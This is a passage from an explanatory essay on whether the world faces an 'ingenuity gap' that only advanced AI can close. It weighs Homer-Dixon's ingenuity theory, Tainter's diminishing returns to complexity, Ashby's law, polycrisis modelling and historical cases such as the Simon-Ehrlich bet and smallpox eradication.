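# Is there an ingenuity gap that only advanced AI can close?

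## What an ingenuity gap is

A society has an ingenuity gap when it doesn't produce and put to use all the practical ideas it needs to solve its problems. The Canadian political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon introduced the concept in *The Ingenuity Gap* (1995), a paper on whether poor countries could adapt to shortages of resources such as water, cropland, forests and fish. In 2000, he extended the concept to every kind of society in a book with the same main title.

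The concept now bears on a debate about artificial intelligence. Some people hold that the world's problems have outgrown human problem-solving, and that only advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, can catch up with them. That position combines four claims:

1. An ingenuity gap exists and is widening.
2. Advanced AI can supply the ideas that are missing.
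3. Nothing else can supply them in time.
4. People should therefore accept the risks of building advanced AI fast.

Any of these claims can be true while another is false. The gap might be real but consist of laws that no parliament will pass, and AI that designs better batteries would not close it. AI might help a great deal without being necessary, if better research agencies or lower consumption could also close the gap. Someone who believes that only AI can close the gap might still not want it built fast, because that also depends on how much harm the unsolved problems would do and on alignment risk, the chance that an advanced AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend, with catastrophic results. *Superintelligence is not the answer to climate change* (Friedman, 2026) describes believers in Silicon Valley for whom no price "in dollars or carbon" is too high for the arrival of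 superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. This is a critic's description, but it shows the most extreme form of the claim that AI should be built fast, held regardless of the size of the gap.

### Ideas as a factor of production

The 1995 paper grew out of a debate about natural limits. Neo-Malthusians, many of them biologists, held that finite resources limit population and consumption. Many economists replied that markets would prompt people to conserve resources, find substitutes and invent, while a third camp blamed the unequal distribution of wealth. Homer-Dixon thought the debate had become sterile. He asked instead whether people can be "smart enough at the right times and places" to keep scarcity from making them worse off.

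Homer-Dixon drew on the economics of growth. In 1957 Robert Solow showed that increases in capital and labour left a sizeable part of economic growth unexplained, and he attributed the rest to technology. Paul Romer later argued that ideas should be treated as a separate factor of production because they are nonrival: one person's use of an idea does not limit another's. A thousand factories can follow an engineer's design at once, though she can work in only one of them at a time. The design may cost a great deal to produce and almost nothing to copy. Homer-Dixon adopted this idea and treated ingenuity as an input like labour, capital and land, one that often substitutes for land and labour by making them more productive.

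Homer-Dixon defined ingenuity as "ideas applied to solve practical social and technical problems". The definition is narrower than "ideas", most of which never serve a practical purpose. It is broader than "innovation" because the ideas need not be new, so a village that copies its neighbour's irrigation rota has supplied itself with ingenuity. More oddly, the amount of ingenuity depends only on how many ideas a society applies, regardless of how good they are or whether they work. A ministry that tries ten bad schemes has supplied more ingenuity than one that tries a single good scheme. He acknowledged that this departs from ordinary usage, and thought a way of grading ideas would be helpful but not essential to his argument.

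Romer wrote mainly about technical ideas such as chemical formulas and industrial designs. This technical ingenuity deals with the physical world and produces things such as a crop for dry soils or a pump that wastes less water. Homer-Dixon's chief addition was social ingenuity, which deals with institutions such as markets, courts, funding agencies and governments. Social ingenuity has to come first, because institutions give inventors some prospect of reward, give experts ways to meet and exchange results, and steer money towards promising work. It can also solve a problem without new technology, as when a government facing poor harvests arranges emergency credit and food transfers in advance.

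### Requirement and supply

Homer-Dixon measured the need for ingenuity against what he called the constant-satisfaction requirement, the least ingenuity a society needs to keep its overall level of satisfaction from falling despite scarcity. He chose this low bar as an analytical benchmark, and it differs from demand, which depends on what people will pay. A disease that medicine has never been able to cure opens no gap in this sense, because nobody is worse off than before. Many of the benefits people hope for from AI would also raise satisfaction rather than keep it from falling, so the 1995 theory does not cover them.

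Supply is the ingenuity that a society actually delivers. First somebody generates a possible solution, and then people put it into practice. A drought-resistant seed that never leaves the research station adds nothing to supply, and neither does a proposed water law that never leaves committee. A gap exists when the requirement for ingenuity (*R*) is greater than the supply (*S*), and it widens when *R* grows faster than *S*. Supply can therefore rise every year while the gap grows, so a rising count of patents or scientific papers cannot by itself show that supply is keeping up with the requirement.

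Homer-Dixon expected the requirement for ingenuity to rise as economic growth made resources scarcer. In 1995 the world's population was growing by 1.6 percent a year and output per head by 1.5 percent, a pace that would double the world economy by 2020. He expected much of that growth to come from heavier use of natural resources. He measured scarcity by the ratio of a resource's consumption to the amount available. As the ratio rises, shortages spread over whole regions, as when the cod fishery collapsed across much of the North Atlantic. They also arrive sooner, as in West Africa, where loggers took a fifth of the forest in the 1980s alone. When several resources run short together, substitutes are also harder to find.

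Renewable resources cause more trouble than minerals, because they belong to living systems. A country that exhausts an iron mine loses the iron. A country that fells its forests loses timber, but also the cover that held soil in place and slowed the runoff of rain, and the silt that follows can clog reservoirs and smother coral reefs. Such systems may change slowly for decades and then flip. To get more out of them, people have to manage them more tightly, with less slack between one event and the next, and a shock then travels further. Those in charge face problems that are more complex and less predictable, with less time to decide. (The anthropologist Joseph Tainter had already argued that complexity itself can become a burden; Homer-Dixon in 1995 started from physical scarcity.)

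### Four limits on supply

Scarcity also increases the supply of ingenuity, because it raises prices and so rewards people who find substitutes. Homer-Dixon accepted this and cited a study of Kenya's Machakos District that supports it, but he argued that four things can keep this response too small or too slow.

Markets fail to price damage to things nobody owns, such as rain cycles and the open sea. Even where owners exist, prices often omit harm to others, such as the silt that an upstream logger sends downriver. Similarly, people invent too little when they cannot capture the benefits of their inventions. Governments can correct prices and property rights, but doing so takes a great deal of social ingenuity, which is itself in short supply.

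**Social friction.** Scarcity drives groups to defend what they have. Drawing on the economist Mancur Olson, Homer-Dixon argued that small, well-placed groups organise faster than large ones and block reforms that would leave them worse off. This is not inevitable. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz found that villagers in Java shared the burden of land shortage. Conflict can also remove rigid institutions and make room for better ones. Homer-Dixon replied that this generally happens only if a challenger wins and restores order, while a long conflict destroys knowledge and capital.

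**Shortage of capital.** Research, roads, law enforcement and buying off opponents of reform all cost money. Skilled people are scarce too. In 1980 sub-Saharan Africa had about 45 research scientists and engineers per million people, compared with 2,900 in developed countries. When capital is scarce, countries tend to spend it on short-term needs, so a country with eroding soil pays for fertiliser before research on erosion-resistant crops.

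The first constraint on science that Homer-Dixon listed was human cognitive limits. Some ecological and social systems have too many interacting parts for anyone to understand. Research also gets more expensive as it advances, and each discovery has to wait for earlier ones. Even finished ideas spread slowly; substituting one metal for another has historically taken 20 to 40 years. Science also needs a stable society, and he pointed to Russia, where the turmoil of the early 1990s crippled the research establishment.

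Market failures and most constraints on science exist whether or not resources are scarce. Social friction and capital shortage matter more to the theory because scarcity can make both worse, so a drought can reduce the supply of ingenuity as well as raise the requirement for it.

### Water scarcity, step by step

In a dry river basin in a poor country, farms and growing cities might draw more water each year from a river and an aquifer. How much ingenuity the people there need depends first on how far ahead they look. Drilling deeper wells would be enough to keep everyone satisfied for the next five years, but to keep their grandchildren satisfied too, they must work out now how to live on what the rain replaces, which is a far harder problem. Logging upstream also fills the reservoirs with silt and makes the river's flow more erratic, so the need for ingenuity rises even if nobody uses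 more water.

The technical part of the answer includes drip irrigation, leak detection and drought-tolerant crops. The social part includes meters, water rights, a price for pumping, loans that let smallholders buy equipment, and a treaty with the people upstream.

Each limit now applies. Groundwater is free to whoever pumps it, so farmers see little reason to pay for drip lines (market failure). The largest landowners, who have the deepest wells, gain as water grows scarce and lobby against meters (social friction). Poor harvests shrink tax revenue, and the government spends what is left on water tankers instead of repairs (shortage of capital). Hydrologists cannot say how far the water table can fall before the wells turn salty (constraints on science). Only the last obstacle is mainly a problem of generating a solution. Drip irrigation and water meters already exist, but the basin lacks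 the means and the agreement to install them.

The effects of environmental stress are mostly indirect, and seldom include fighting over a resource such as a well. In an interview for the Canada School of Public Service's *Reflections by Thomas Homer-Dixon* (2026), Homer-Dixon said that people grow poorer and migrate, governments lose revenue, and the groups that already control the resource gain power over the state. These effects all weaken the later supply of ingenuity, which is why the 1995 paper warned of a self-reinforcing spiral.

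### From poor countries to all societies

*The Ingenuity Gap* (2000) extended Homer-Dixon's argument beyond natural resources. He still regarded poor countries as the most vulnerable, but wrote that rich ones "are not immune". A Carnegie Endowment summary (2000) of his talk on the book lists gaps at three levels: global (climate change and financial crises), national (antibiotic resistance and chronic health-care crises) and individual (information overload).

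The new cause was the complexity and pace of systems that people had built. Homer-Dixon's lecture to the Royal Society, *Ingenuity Theory*, used the car engine as an example. Engineers improve it by adding parts, which makes the driver's life easier, but when it breaks down, only a specialist can repair it. Finance and power grids have also become more complex, with more links, faster traffic and less slack, and he cited the financial crisis of 1997–98, which spread around the world. He also regrouped the limits on the supply of ingenuity into brains, science, markets and politics. This gave human cognition its own heading, whereas in 1995 it had been one item under science.

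The benchmark also shifted. On the book's first page, as quoted in a reader's review on Goodreads, societies need more ingenuity to "improve their well-being", not just to keep it from falling. This makes a gap much easier to find but harder to check, since a surveyor can estimate the ratio of water used to water available but not the pace of modern life.

In *Worrying Efficiently*, her review of the book for Issues in Science and Technology, Barbara Boyle Torrey reports that Homer-Dixon expected technical advances to continue but social ingenuity to run out. One of his cases was a CIA task force that sifted masses of data for early signs of state failure. Its three best indicators caught two of three real failures but also raised 50 false alarms. In the Canada School of Public Service interview, he still held that people are good at making laptops but poor at large-scale collective action,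 and he doubted AI would correct this imbalance.

People can close an ingenuity gap by needing less ingenuity as well as by supplying more. Gerrie (2005), in *Are We Running Out of Ingenuity?*, complains that the term hides the first option, because "ingenuity" sounds like a good thing and "gap" sounds like a deficit, so more ingenuity seems the natural remedy. This criticism is fair to the phrase but less fair to Homer-Dixon, who coined it. His book states that a society can reduce the requirement, increase the supply or do both, and he told the Royal Society that the one overriding imperative was to slow the growth of the requirement by using fewer materials and building more slack into food, power and financial systems. Anyone who claims that only AI can close the gap must therefore also show that reducing the requirement cannot close it.

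### What the theory leaves open

Homer-Dixon called his argument "heuristic and illuminative, not quantitative". He had no precise measure of ingenuity and hoped later researchers would devise one. This is a serious problem because, without a measure, observers tend to infer the gap from the failure. They see a country in trouble and conclude that it ran short of ideas, but a gap inferred this way cannot be evidence of what caused the trouble.

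He added that enough ingenuity is necessary but not sufficient for constant satisfaction, since much depends on who gets the ideas and what they use them for. A large gap indicates that the harm will probably last, but not how severe it is, because a minor nuisance may take enormous ingenuity to remove and a deadly problem very little.

Three decades ago, Homer-Dixon's paper forecast that the world would divide into societies that could keep up their supply of ingenuity and those that could not, and that resource crises would be "regional rather than global".

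For a long time the division was hard to see in the poverty figures. From 1980 to 2019, between 85 and 95 percent of the world's extremely poor people lived in countries that had reduced poverty over the preceding decade, according to *Extreme Poverty* (Mahler, 2026), a World Bank study. Now more than half live in countries where poverty has risen over the past ten years. Incomes began to diverge earlier. The World Bank's *Extreme Poverty is Rising Fast in Economies Hit by Conflict, Instability* (2025) compares 39 such economies with other developing ones. Income per head in the 39 has barely changed since 2010 and is about $1,500 a year, while elsewhere it has more than doubled, to an average of $6,900. So the world has divided, but later than the forecast suggested, and China and South Korea are among the countries that moved out of poverty.

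It is less clear whether a shortage of ingenuity caused the division. Mahler examines conflict, poor economic management and corruption, and finds at least one of them in 33 of the 43 countries that are not on course to reduce extreme poverty to 10 percent by 2050. Scarcity is a less obvious cause, since the World Bank calculates that the 39 troubled economies get over 13 percent of their GDP from natural resources, three times the share in other developing countries. A defender of the theory could reply that oil and copper can't replace water and soil, and that corrupt government is itself a lack of social ingenuity. That may be right, but if the theory counts bad government as a lack of ingenuity, finding bad government does little to support it.

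The forecast of regional crises did worse. *Synchronous Failure* (Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues, 2015) used the financial, energy and food crises of 2008–09 to show how trouble in several systems can combine and spread across the world. Food prices spiked internationally again in 2022. In November 2026 the UN's food price index was still 17.6 percent below its March 2022 peak, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Food Prices Extend Monthly Fall in November* (2026). The hardship, though, has stayed much more regional than the shocks. Acute food insecurity affects 18 percent of people in the World Bank's 39 economies, eighteen times the average for other developing countries.

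## The argument that complexity outruns problem-solving

Homer-Dixon's 1995 theory starts with a resource shortage. Seven years earlier, the American anthropologist Joseph Tainter had argued that the trouble comes from a society's own solutions. Even a society with good soil and able leaders can find each new problem harder to deal with than the last, because it is still devoting resources to its solutions to the old ones. If he was right, an ingenuity gap can open without a drought or an exhausted mine.

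Tainter (1988), in *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, sought a single explanation for the collapse of societies as different as western Rome, the lowland Maya and the Chacoans of the American Southwest. He defined complexity as how many different parts and roles a society has and how much organisation binds them. A farming village that takes on a full-time judge and a tax collector grows more complex even if its harvest stays the same. He defined collapse as a large loss of complexity within a few decades, in a society that had maintained or been building towards its level of complexity for more than one or two generations. He excluded the Carolingian Empire, which he regarded as a failed attempt to build an empire.

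### How solutions pile up costs

Societies solve problems mostly by adding to what they already have. *Social complexity and sustainability* (Tainter, 2006) lists the usual additions: more elaborate technology, new institutions, more specialists, another level of officials, tighter rules, and more information. These additions usually work, and people can make them quickly because they build on what already exists.

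Each addition to a society's complexity takes energy, labour, money or time for as long as the society keeps it. Before fossil fuels, people had to work harder to support it, which they generally avoid. The !Kung of the Kalahari needed only two and a half days a week to get their food, and they preferred leisure to producing more. Tainter therefore thinks people usually build complex societies because a problem forces them to, and he rejects the older view that they do so whenever they have a surplus.

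People also try the solutions that need the fewest resources first, just as miners dig the most accessible ore first. Later problems need solutions that take more resources, and these often only restore the situation that existed before the problem arose. The return on each further investment in complexity therefore falls.

Tainter draws this as a curve of the total benefit, *B(C)*, that a society gets from a level of complexity, *C*. The slope is the marginal return, or the extra benefit from one more unit of complexity. The curve climbs steeply at first. At *C1* it begins to flatten, so more complexity still helps, but each addition helps less than the one before. Benefits peak at *C2*. Beyond that point, more complexity reduces them, and at *C3* the society gets only the benefit it got at *C1*, though it has to support much more complexity.

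A society between *C1* and *C2* is still gaining from complexity, but Tainter holds that it is already becoming vulnerable to collapse. *Excerpts from the Collapse of Complex Societies* gives two reasons. First, the society spends its reserves on routine upkeep, so it must meet any large shock out of its current budget. Rome survived enormous defeats by Hannibal in the late third century BC, when conquest still brought high returns, but proportionally smaller losses at Hadrianople in AD 378 crippled it. Second, people get less for their taxes. Farmers and landowners see the roads decay and the frontier weaken, and they withhold support or try to break away. In the later Roman Empire, overtaxed peasants put up little resistance to invaders.

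### The figures

Tainter supported the claim of falling returns with figures from farming, schooling and medicine. Between 1850 and 1910, American dairy farmers extended production into the winter, fed their cows better and improved sanitation. Annual yield per cow rose by 50 percent, but output per unit of labour fell by 17.5 percent. The series ends before tractors and milking machines became common. Output per worker rose enormously after that, so the decline was not permanent, though Tainter could fairly answer that the improvement depended on fossil fuel.

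In northern Greece, labour applied at about 200 hours per hectare a year was about 15 times as productive as labour applied at 2,000 hours. These figures presumably compare the last hours worked at each rate, since Tainter's 1988 book charts them as marginal productivity. They can't be averages, because ten times the hours at a fifteenth of the output per hour would produce a smaller harvest, and Tainter says the harvest was larger.

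The medical figure is weaker. Tainter divided American life expectancy by health spending as a share of national product and found that the ratio fell by nearly 60 percent between 1930 and 1982. He explained that medicine had dealt with the inexpensive diseases first. The basic research behind penicillin, for example, cost no more than $20,000. But the ratio would fall in almost any country that spent more on health. If the share spent on health tripled, people would have to live three times as long to keep the ratio level. The ratio also leaves out everything medicine does besides prolonging life, such as relieving pain, and because it is an average, it doesn't measure the effect of additional spending.

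Schooling is a cleaner test. In 1924 S.G. Strumilin calculated that the first two years of education raised a Soviet worker's skills by 14.5 percent a year, the third year by 8 percent and the next three by only 4 to 5 percent a year. These are marginal returns, and they fall, but the decline is within one activity, and people can move to a new activity when an old one stops being worthwhile. Tainter's figures are good evidence that returns fall in particular kinds of work, but much weaker evidence that they fall for a whole society.

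### Rome, Byzantium and industrial Europe

Western Rome is Tainter's example of collapse, one of three possible outcomes in his history. Conquest paid for itself while Rome had treasuries to seize, but afterwards it had to pay for garrisoning and governing each province out of yearly harvests. In AD 64 Nero, short of money, cut the silver in the denarius from 98 to 93 percent, and within two centuries his successors had made the currency worthless. Between 235 and 284 the empire had 26 legitimate emperors and perhaps 50 usurpers. Diocletian and Constantine rescued it by making it more complex. They doubled the army, raised taxes, conscripted labour and dictated people's occupations. Peasants abandoned their land, the population did not recover from earlier plagues, and in 476 unpaid Germanic troops overthrew the last emperor in Italy. The Germanic kingdoms that followed defended the same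 territory at lower cost.

Byzantium, the eastern half of the Roman Empire, survived by simplifying. In the seventh century it lost Syria, Palestine and Egypt, its richest provinces, to Arab armies. The government had already halved soldiers' pay in 616. It halved pay again around 659 and still couldn't afford it, so it gave soldiers land in exchange for hereditary military service and merged provincial administration into the army. Cities shrank to fortified hilltops, and literature consisted of little more than the lives of saints. But the soldiers now fed themselves and fought for their own farms, and after 840 the empire nearly doubled in size. Tainter knows of no other society that has done this. In *Fragile, impermanent things* (McKenzie, 2025), an interview for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he said the Byzantines did it only because "their backs were to the wall".

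Tainter uses industrial Europe as his example of continued growth sustained by new energy. From the fifteenth century, European states drove up one another's military costs. Cannon made stone castles useless, so cities built low, thick walls with angled bastions. Siena built them against Florence, ran out of money for its army and lost its independence anyway. Several states increased their armies tenfold between 1500 and 1700, but their rivals kept pace and land warfare mostly ended in stalemate. Tainter thinks that collapse happens only in a power vacuum, and no European state could drop out of the competition, because a neighbour would have absorbed it. New resources saved the Europeans, first the produce of foreign lands and later fossil and nuclear fuels. Tainter gives some of the credit to ingenuity and some to luck, since the resources had to exist before anyone could find them.

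### Would AI be a subsidy or another layer?

Tainter's most far-reaching remedy for the cost of complexity is to revolutionise an activity so that its parts make one another cheaper. James Watt's steam engine made coal cheaper by pumping water out of mines, and cheaper coal made it worthwhile to build more engines. Returns rose even as society became more complex. He also cites the American military since the 1970s, which grew far more complex as it adopted satellites, sensors and precision weapons but saved money on munitions and personnel.

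Advanced AI could work in the same way. Much of the cost of complexity comes from specialists, and AI that did the work of engineers, clerks and researchers would reduce that cost. If it also helped people design better AI and cheaper power, each gain would make further gains easier, as happened with coal.

The comparison with coal is imperfect because coal supplied energy, while AI consumes it, along with a great deal of hardware. Roman (2023), in *Theories and Models*, a review of collapse theories, includes the rising economic and environmental costs of deep learning among its examples of diminishing returns. This example is less damaging than it seems, because Tainter's curve depends on the cost of solving a given problem, which can fall even as the cost of building the next AI system rises. A more serious worry is what institutions do with AI. Roman observes that societies usually expand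 their existing structures and seldom rebuild them. For example, a hospital that buys a diagnostic system, keeps all its old procedures and then hires people to audit the system has become more complex.

AI could be a subsidy of labour if it replaces expensive work, or something closer to Siena's bastions if rivals buy it only to keep up with each other. The outcome depends on whether AI lowers the total cost of solving a problem, including power, hardware, supervision and the repair of its mistakes.

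Even the favourable case gives limited support to the claim that only AI can close the gap. A cheap new source of energy would also support complexity, and Tainter considers every remedy temporary. He told McKenzie that crises would continue even if the world switched completely to renewable energy. By the same reasoning, AI would help for a while, possibly a long while, but the society it supported would keep producing new problems.

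### Ashby's law

A separate argument that problems outrun solutions comes from control theory, the study of how a regulator keeps a system near a desired state. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out the law of requisite variety, where variety means the number of distinct kinds of thing. He showed that a regulator with few kinds of response cannot fully control a system that faces many kinds of disturbance.

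Suppose that 1,000 kinds of disturbance can strike a system, that its regulator has 50 responses, and that any one response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance it meets. At least one response must then serve for 20 or more disturbances, so there will be at least 20 kinds of outcome however well the regulator chooses. In general, *D* disturbances and *R* responses leave at least *D*/*R* kinds of outcome, so the regulator in this example would need 1,000 responses to reduce the outcomes to a single kind.

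The worry is that societies will face more disturbances as finance, food and power systems become more closely linked, while governments keep using much the same responses. An AI that could devise and choose among far more responses would then seem the obvious remedy.

But the condition in the second supposition often fails. A sea wall stops every wave lower than itself, and a grain store covers a shortage whether drought, war or locusts caused it. In such cases one response deals with many disturbances, so slack substitutes for a variety of responses. This is another reason Homer-Dixon's advice to build more slack into food and power systems makes sense.

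The responses also don't have to come from a single mind. The 1,000 disturbances might be combinations of three separate local problems, each with ten forms. Three local bodies with ten responses each could then meet every combination, even if each body knew only about its own problem. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that markets work this way. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users all over the world economise without needing to know why. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom made a related case for overlapping local bodies, drawing on fisheries and irrigation systems that their users ran themselves. Such bodies can try different rules side by side and copy what works.

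This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a complex world needs a single controlling intelligence. It works less well when actions in one place change the problem in another, as with infectious disease or greenhouse gases, because local bodies then have to coordinate and the usual market failures apply. AI could propose more responses there, but Ashby counted only those the regulator can carry out.

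### The polycrisis model

At the Cascade Institute, which he founded, Homer-Dixon now works on the links between problems. In the Canada School of Public Service interview, he distinguished complicated things from complex ones. A mechanical clock is complicated, but a repairer can take it apart and find the bent cog. A complex system behaves in ways that nobody could predict from its parts.

His team's Polycrisis Core Model treats the world as 11 linked systems, including energy, food, health, inequality and world order, each of which can take one of several states. *Pathways to the Hope Attractor* (Cascade Institute, 2026) describes a large matrix in which the team estimates how each state of each system would affect the other systems in 2040. The method, which Homer-Dixon (2025) calls cross-impact balance analysis in *Polycrisis Core Model v2.5*, combines many qualitative judgements and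 searches for sets of states that reinforce one another. Even with only three states per system, there would be 3¹¹, or 177,147, combinations, so the search needs a computer.

Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues (2025), in *Polycrisis Core Model*, find three distinct outcomes for 2040 and describe all three as probable. Two would make people worse off, and one would bring an enormous improvement. The three are not necessarily equally likely, so the odds against a good future are not necessarily two to one. In *Polycrisis Core Model, v3.0*, Homer-Dixon (2026) examines the routes towards what he calls the Hope Attractor. An attractor is a condition in which a system tends to settle.

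The model has a good outcome that can sustain itself, which is encouraging and differs from Tainter's picture, in which every remedy is temporary. But the estimates in the matrix are the judgements of the team and its contributors, so the results follow from those judgements. The institute calls the model a "crude look at the whole". World3, the older global model behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972), is easier to check because it calculates population, pollution and output over time, which researchers have compared with events. Roman reports that its standard run has matched the historical record well. However, the decline in that run comes in the twenty-first century, and a good match during the earlier growth is limited evidence about the decline.

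### Measurement and rival explanations

The British anthropologist Edmund Leach reviewed Tainter's book in the London Review of Books when it appeared, and Resilience's *The Tainterian dynamic and the advent of the 'Great Simplification'* (2026) cites his review for the criticism that the theory is too simple and too universal. The criticism has some force because complexity and its benefits are hard to measure. A historian can count soldiers and officials, but not how many officials equal one aqueduct in complexity or how much peace each of them provided. This makes it tempting to place a society past *C1* only after it has fallen. Tainter himself has described Byzantium in different ways, presenting it as an example of resilience in 2006 and telling McKenzie in 2025 that what happened there "was a collapse".

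Defenders can point out that rough measures are enough to show a strong trend. Rome's currency lost its silver while its army and taxes grew, which shows, even without a precise unit of complexity, that the state was spending more just to maintain itself. That is a fair point about Rome, which has unusually good records.

Formal models have not settled the matter. *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* (2018) represents a society as a chain of energy stocks, with one stock, bureaucracy, standing for complexity. In some runs the society declines fast enough to count as a collapse, and production has a strongly nonlinear relationship with the size of the bureaucracy. The paper presents this as support for Tainter. The model does show that his mechanism is coherent, but because it assumes its rules, it cannot show that Rome followed them. Roman warns that many different settings of a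 detailed historical model may fit the same record, which would make the exercise sophisticated curve-fitting. Tainter himself doubts that equations can capture a society. Peter Turchin, a leading figure in the mathematical study of history, replies that disciplines usually mature only once they have mathematical theory.

Turchin also offers a rival explanation, structural-demographic theory, which he developed with others and which attributes instability to the interaction of population, the state and elites. Population growth pushes down wages and enriches landowners and employers. The elite then grows faster than the number of elite positions. Its disappointed members compete for power and recruit followers among the poor, while the state runs out of money to buy them off. On this account, a society can break down even if its engineers and administrators are as inventive as ever.

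Luke Kemp, who studies extreme risks at Cambridge, puts the blame on domination. Wismayer describes his book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) in *Humanity's Endgame* (2025) as a history of collapse which argues that today's globalised society is itself nearing the edge. Kemp's account, the subject of The Great Simplification's *Ep 194*, is that small groups gain control of resources, build hierarchies on that control and extract more and more from everyone else, until inequality leaves the society brittle. (Kemp also contributed judgements to Homer-Dixon's model, so the camps are not sealed off from each other.)

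The standard reply, which Roman also gives, is that class conflict and bad elites are always present and so cannot explain why a society falls when it does. Tainter told McKenzie that most Roman emperors acted rationally and simply faced problems beyond their means. But the level of inequality changes, and a rising level could explain the timing. Falling returns can also last for centuries before anything breaks, so Tainter also has trouble explaining the timing. Some of his evidence supports Kemp's view equally well. By AD 400, about 20 senatorial families owned most of Gaul and Italy, and Tainter himself notes that in a hierarchy the benefits of complexity often go to those at the top while those at the bottom bear the burden.

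How much AI could help depends on which explanation is right. If Tainter is right, anything that reduces the resources needed to solve problems helps. If Turchin or Kemp is right, such savings would do little for a society whose elites are fighting over positions or taking most of the gains, and AI owned by a few people could leave it worse off. The historical evidence does not clearly favour one explanation, and they may all describe parts of the same process.

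### Tainter on the present

Many readers apply Tainter's theory to the present more confidently than he does. He told McKenzie in March 2025 that humans are "a species that muddles through" and that he saw no sign of collapse in current discontent. He recalled becoming depressed during the 2008–09 crisis, when oil had reached $140 a barrel and he thought the end might be coming, but he had not foreseen fracking. In *Why Complex Societies Collapse*, Donald (2025) interviewed him that August and was surprised to hear him say there is nothing special about today's world. Resilience describes the same caution in a February 2026 interview and calls it reasonable, because a few years of news can't confirm or refute a theory about centuries.

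Tainter is less reluctant to apply the mechanism to contemporary societies. *Sustainability of Complex Societies* (Tainter, 1995) stated that diminishing returns to problem-solving will limit how well they can deal with global change. Thirty years later he told McKenzie that people could probably adapt to climate change, but would need more complexity to do so and might not be able to bear the cost. He also worried that a society running on renewable electricity might be unable to raise its energy supply quickly in an emergency. He thinks a collapse today would be global, because no society is isolated any longer, and would quickly kill billions of people. In the ancient world, by contrast, he thought much of the population could gain when an expensive state fell apart.

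Tainter disagrees with economists who expect innovation to overcome any shortage as long as prices reward it. He said they assume, without noticing, that innovation stays as productive as it has always been. He thinks innovation is getting more expensive, like everything else, and has co-written a study of patents to show this.

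## The argument that the supply of ideas is keeping up

A good deal of history supports the economists whom Tainter thinks complacent. They agree that problems keep arriving, but they expect people to invent solutions, and to try harder when a shortage is worse. If they are right, a society can face many hard problems without having an ingenuity gap.

### How scarcity prompts invention

In 1965 the Danish economist Ester Boserup proposed that the size of a population determines how people farm, reversing Thomas Malthus's view that the food supply determines the size of a population. Where land is plentiful, villagers burn a patch of forest, plant it for a year or two and leave it fallow for twenty. As their numbers grow, they shorten the fallow, start using ploughs and manure, and eventually crop the same field every year. Often they already knew these methods but had put off using them because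 they take more work. Boserup expected each hour of labour to yield less as farming intensified, which fits Tainter's figures from northern Greece.

Yujiro Hayami and Vernon Ruttan explained the direction of invention mainly by prices. In 1971 they compared Japan, where land was expensive, with the United States, where labour was. Japanese breeders developed rice that responded well to fertiliser, which raised the yield of each field, while American inventors built reapers and tractors that let each worker farm more land. Farm output grew at similar rates in the two countries over roughly eighty years. Economists call this induced innovation, because the scarcest input induces people to look for ways to save it. Public research stations did much of the research in response to pressure from farmers, so innovation depended on institutions as well as prices.

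The American economist Julian Simon argued in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981) that shortages usually leave people better off in the end than if the shortages had never happened. For example, when a growing population needs more copper, the price rises, and somebody finds a new deposit, makes thinner wire or develops a substitute. People still benefit from these after the shortage ends. Simon welcomed population growth because he considered the human mind the ultimate resource.

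Homer-Dixon accepted that prices work this way and argued only that the response can be too small or too slow. In rich countries, the response has mostly been large enough. The economist Kuruc (2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that natural resources have little influence on living standards in the modern economy, especially in developed countries. This conclusion is a serious problem for the 1995 theory as an account of the whole world. It applies less to a farmer in a dry river basin, who can't easily buy what the land has stopped producing.

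### The Simon–Ehrlich bet

In 1980 Simon offered to bet that raw materials would get cheaper. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had predicted mass famine in *The Population Bomb*, accepted with two colleagues. They chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and bought $200 worth of each on paper. Simon would pay them the difference if the bundle's inflation-adjusted price had risen after ten years, and they would pay him if it had fallen. The world's population grew by about 800 million during the decade, yet all five metals became cheaper in real terms, and in 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

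Simon was also lucky in the dates of his bet. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, followed the same five metals from 1900 to 2007 and found that Ehrlich would have won most such bets, by a wide margin. In 2024 the data scientist Hannah Ritchie checked the bet decade by decade and found large swings, with Simon winning some decades and Ehrlich others (Econlib, *A Longer-Term Simon-Ehrlich Bet*). Simon always admitted that he could lose.

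The bets Ehrlich would have won in other periods don't establish that metals grew steadily scarcer. A price can rise in most ten-year periods and still end the century where it began if it crashes once or twice. More importantly, metal prices are a poor test of ingenuity. They also respond to wars, recessions and cartels (the tin cartel collapsed in 1985). And Homer-Dixon always saw minerals as the easy case, and worried more about soil, water and forests.

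Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider later proposed a second bet on 15 trends, including global temperature, carbon dioxide and cropland per person. Simon declined because he wanted to bet on human welfare. *Truth Serum*, from Bet On It, quotes a later check of the indicators he preferred, which finds that he would have lost only on skin cancer. Life expectancy rose from 66.1 years in 1994 to 72.6 in 2018. Ehrlich's trends track the pressures that raise the requirement for ingenuity. Whether there is a gap depends on whether people have met that requirement, which is what Simon's indicators track, so he had the better case on that question.

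### Large problems that people solved

Optimists also point out that people in many periods have thought their world was becoming unmanageable. Around AD 200 the Christian writer Tertullian complained that humanity had become a burden to the earth. In 1865 William Stanley Jevons warned that Britain's industry would suffer as cheap coal ran out. In 1898 the chemist William Crookes told the British Association that wheat-eating nations would go short of bread unless chemists learned to make fertiliser from the nitrogen in the air. Fritz Haber did this in the laboratory in 1909, and the chemical company BASF opened a factory in 1913.

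Crookes is a strange witness for complacency, though. The shortage he predicted did not arrive, partly because chemists did what he asked.

Some of the successes are enormous. One is the eradication of smallpox, which killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. The World Health Organization began an intensified campaign in 1967, when the disease still infected at least 10 million people a year, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. Edward Jenner had tested a smallpox vaccine in 1796, so the central technical idea was 181 years old by then. The campaign added a vaccine that could survive tropical heat, a forked needle that used less vaccine per person, and a better plan, which was to find outbreaks and vaccinate the people around each one. This took far less vaccine than treating whole populations.

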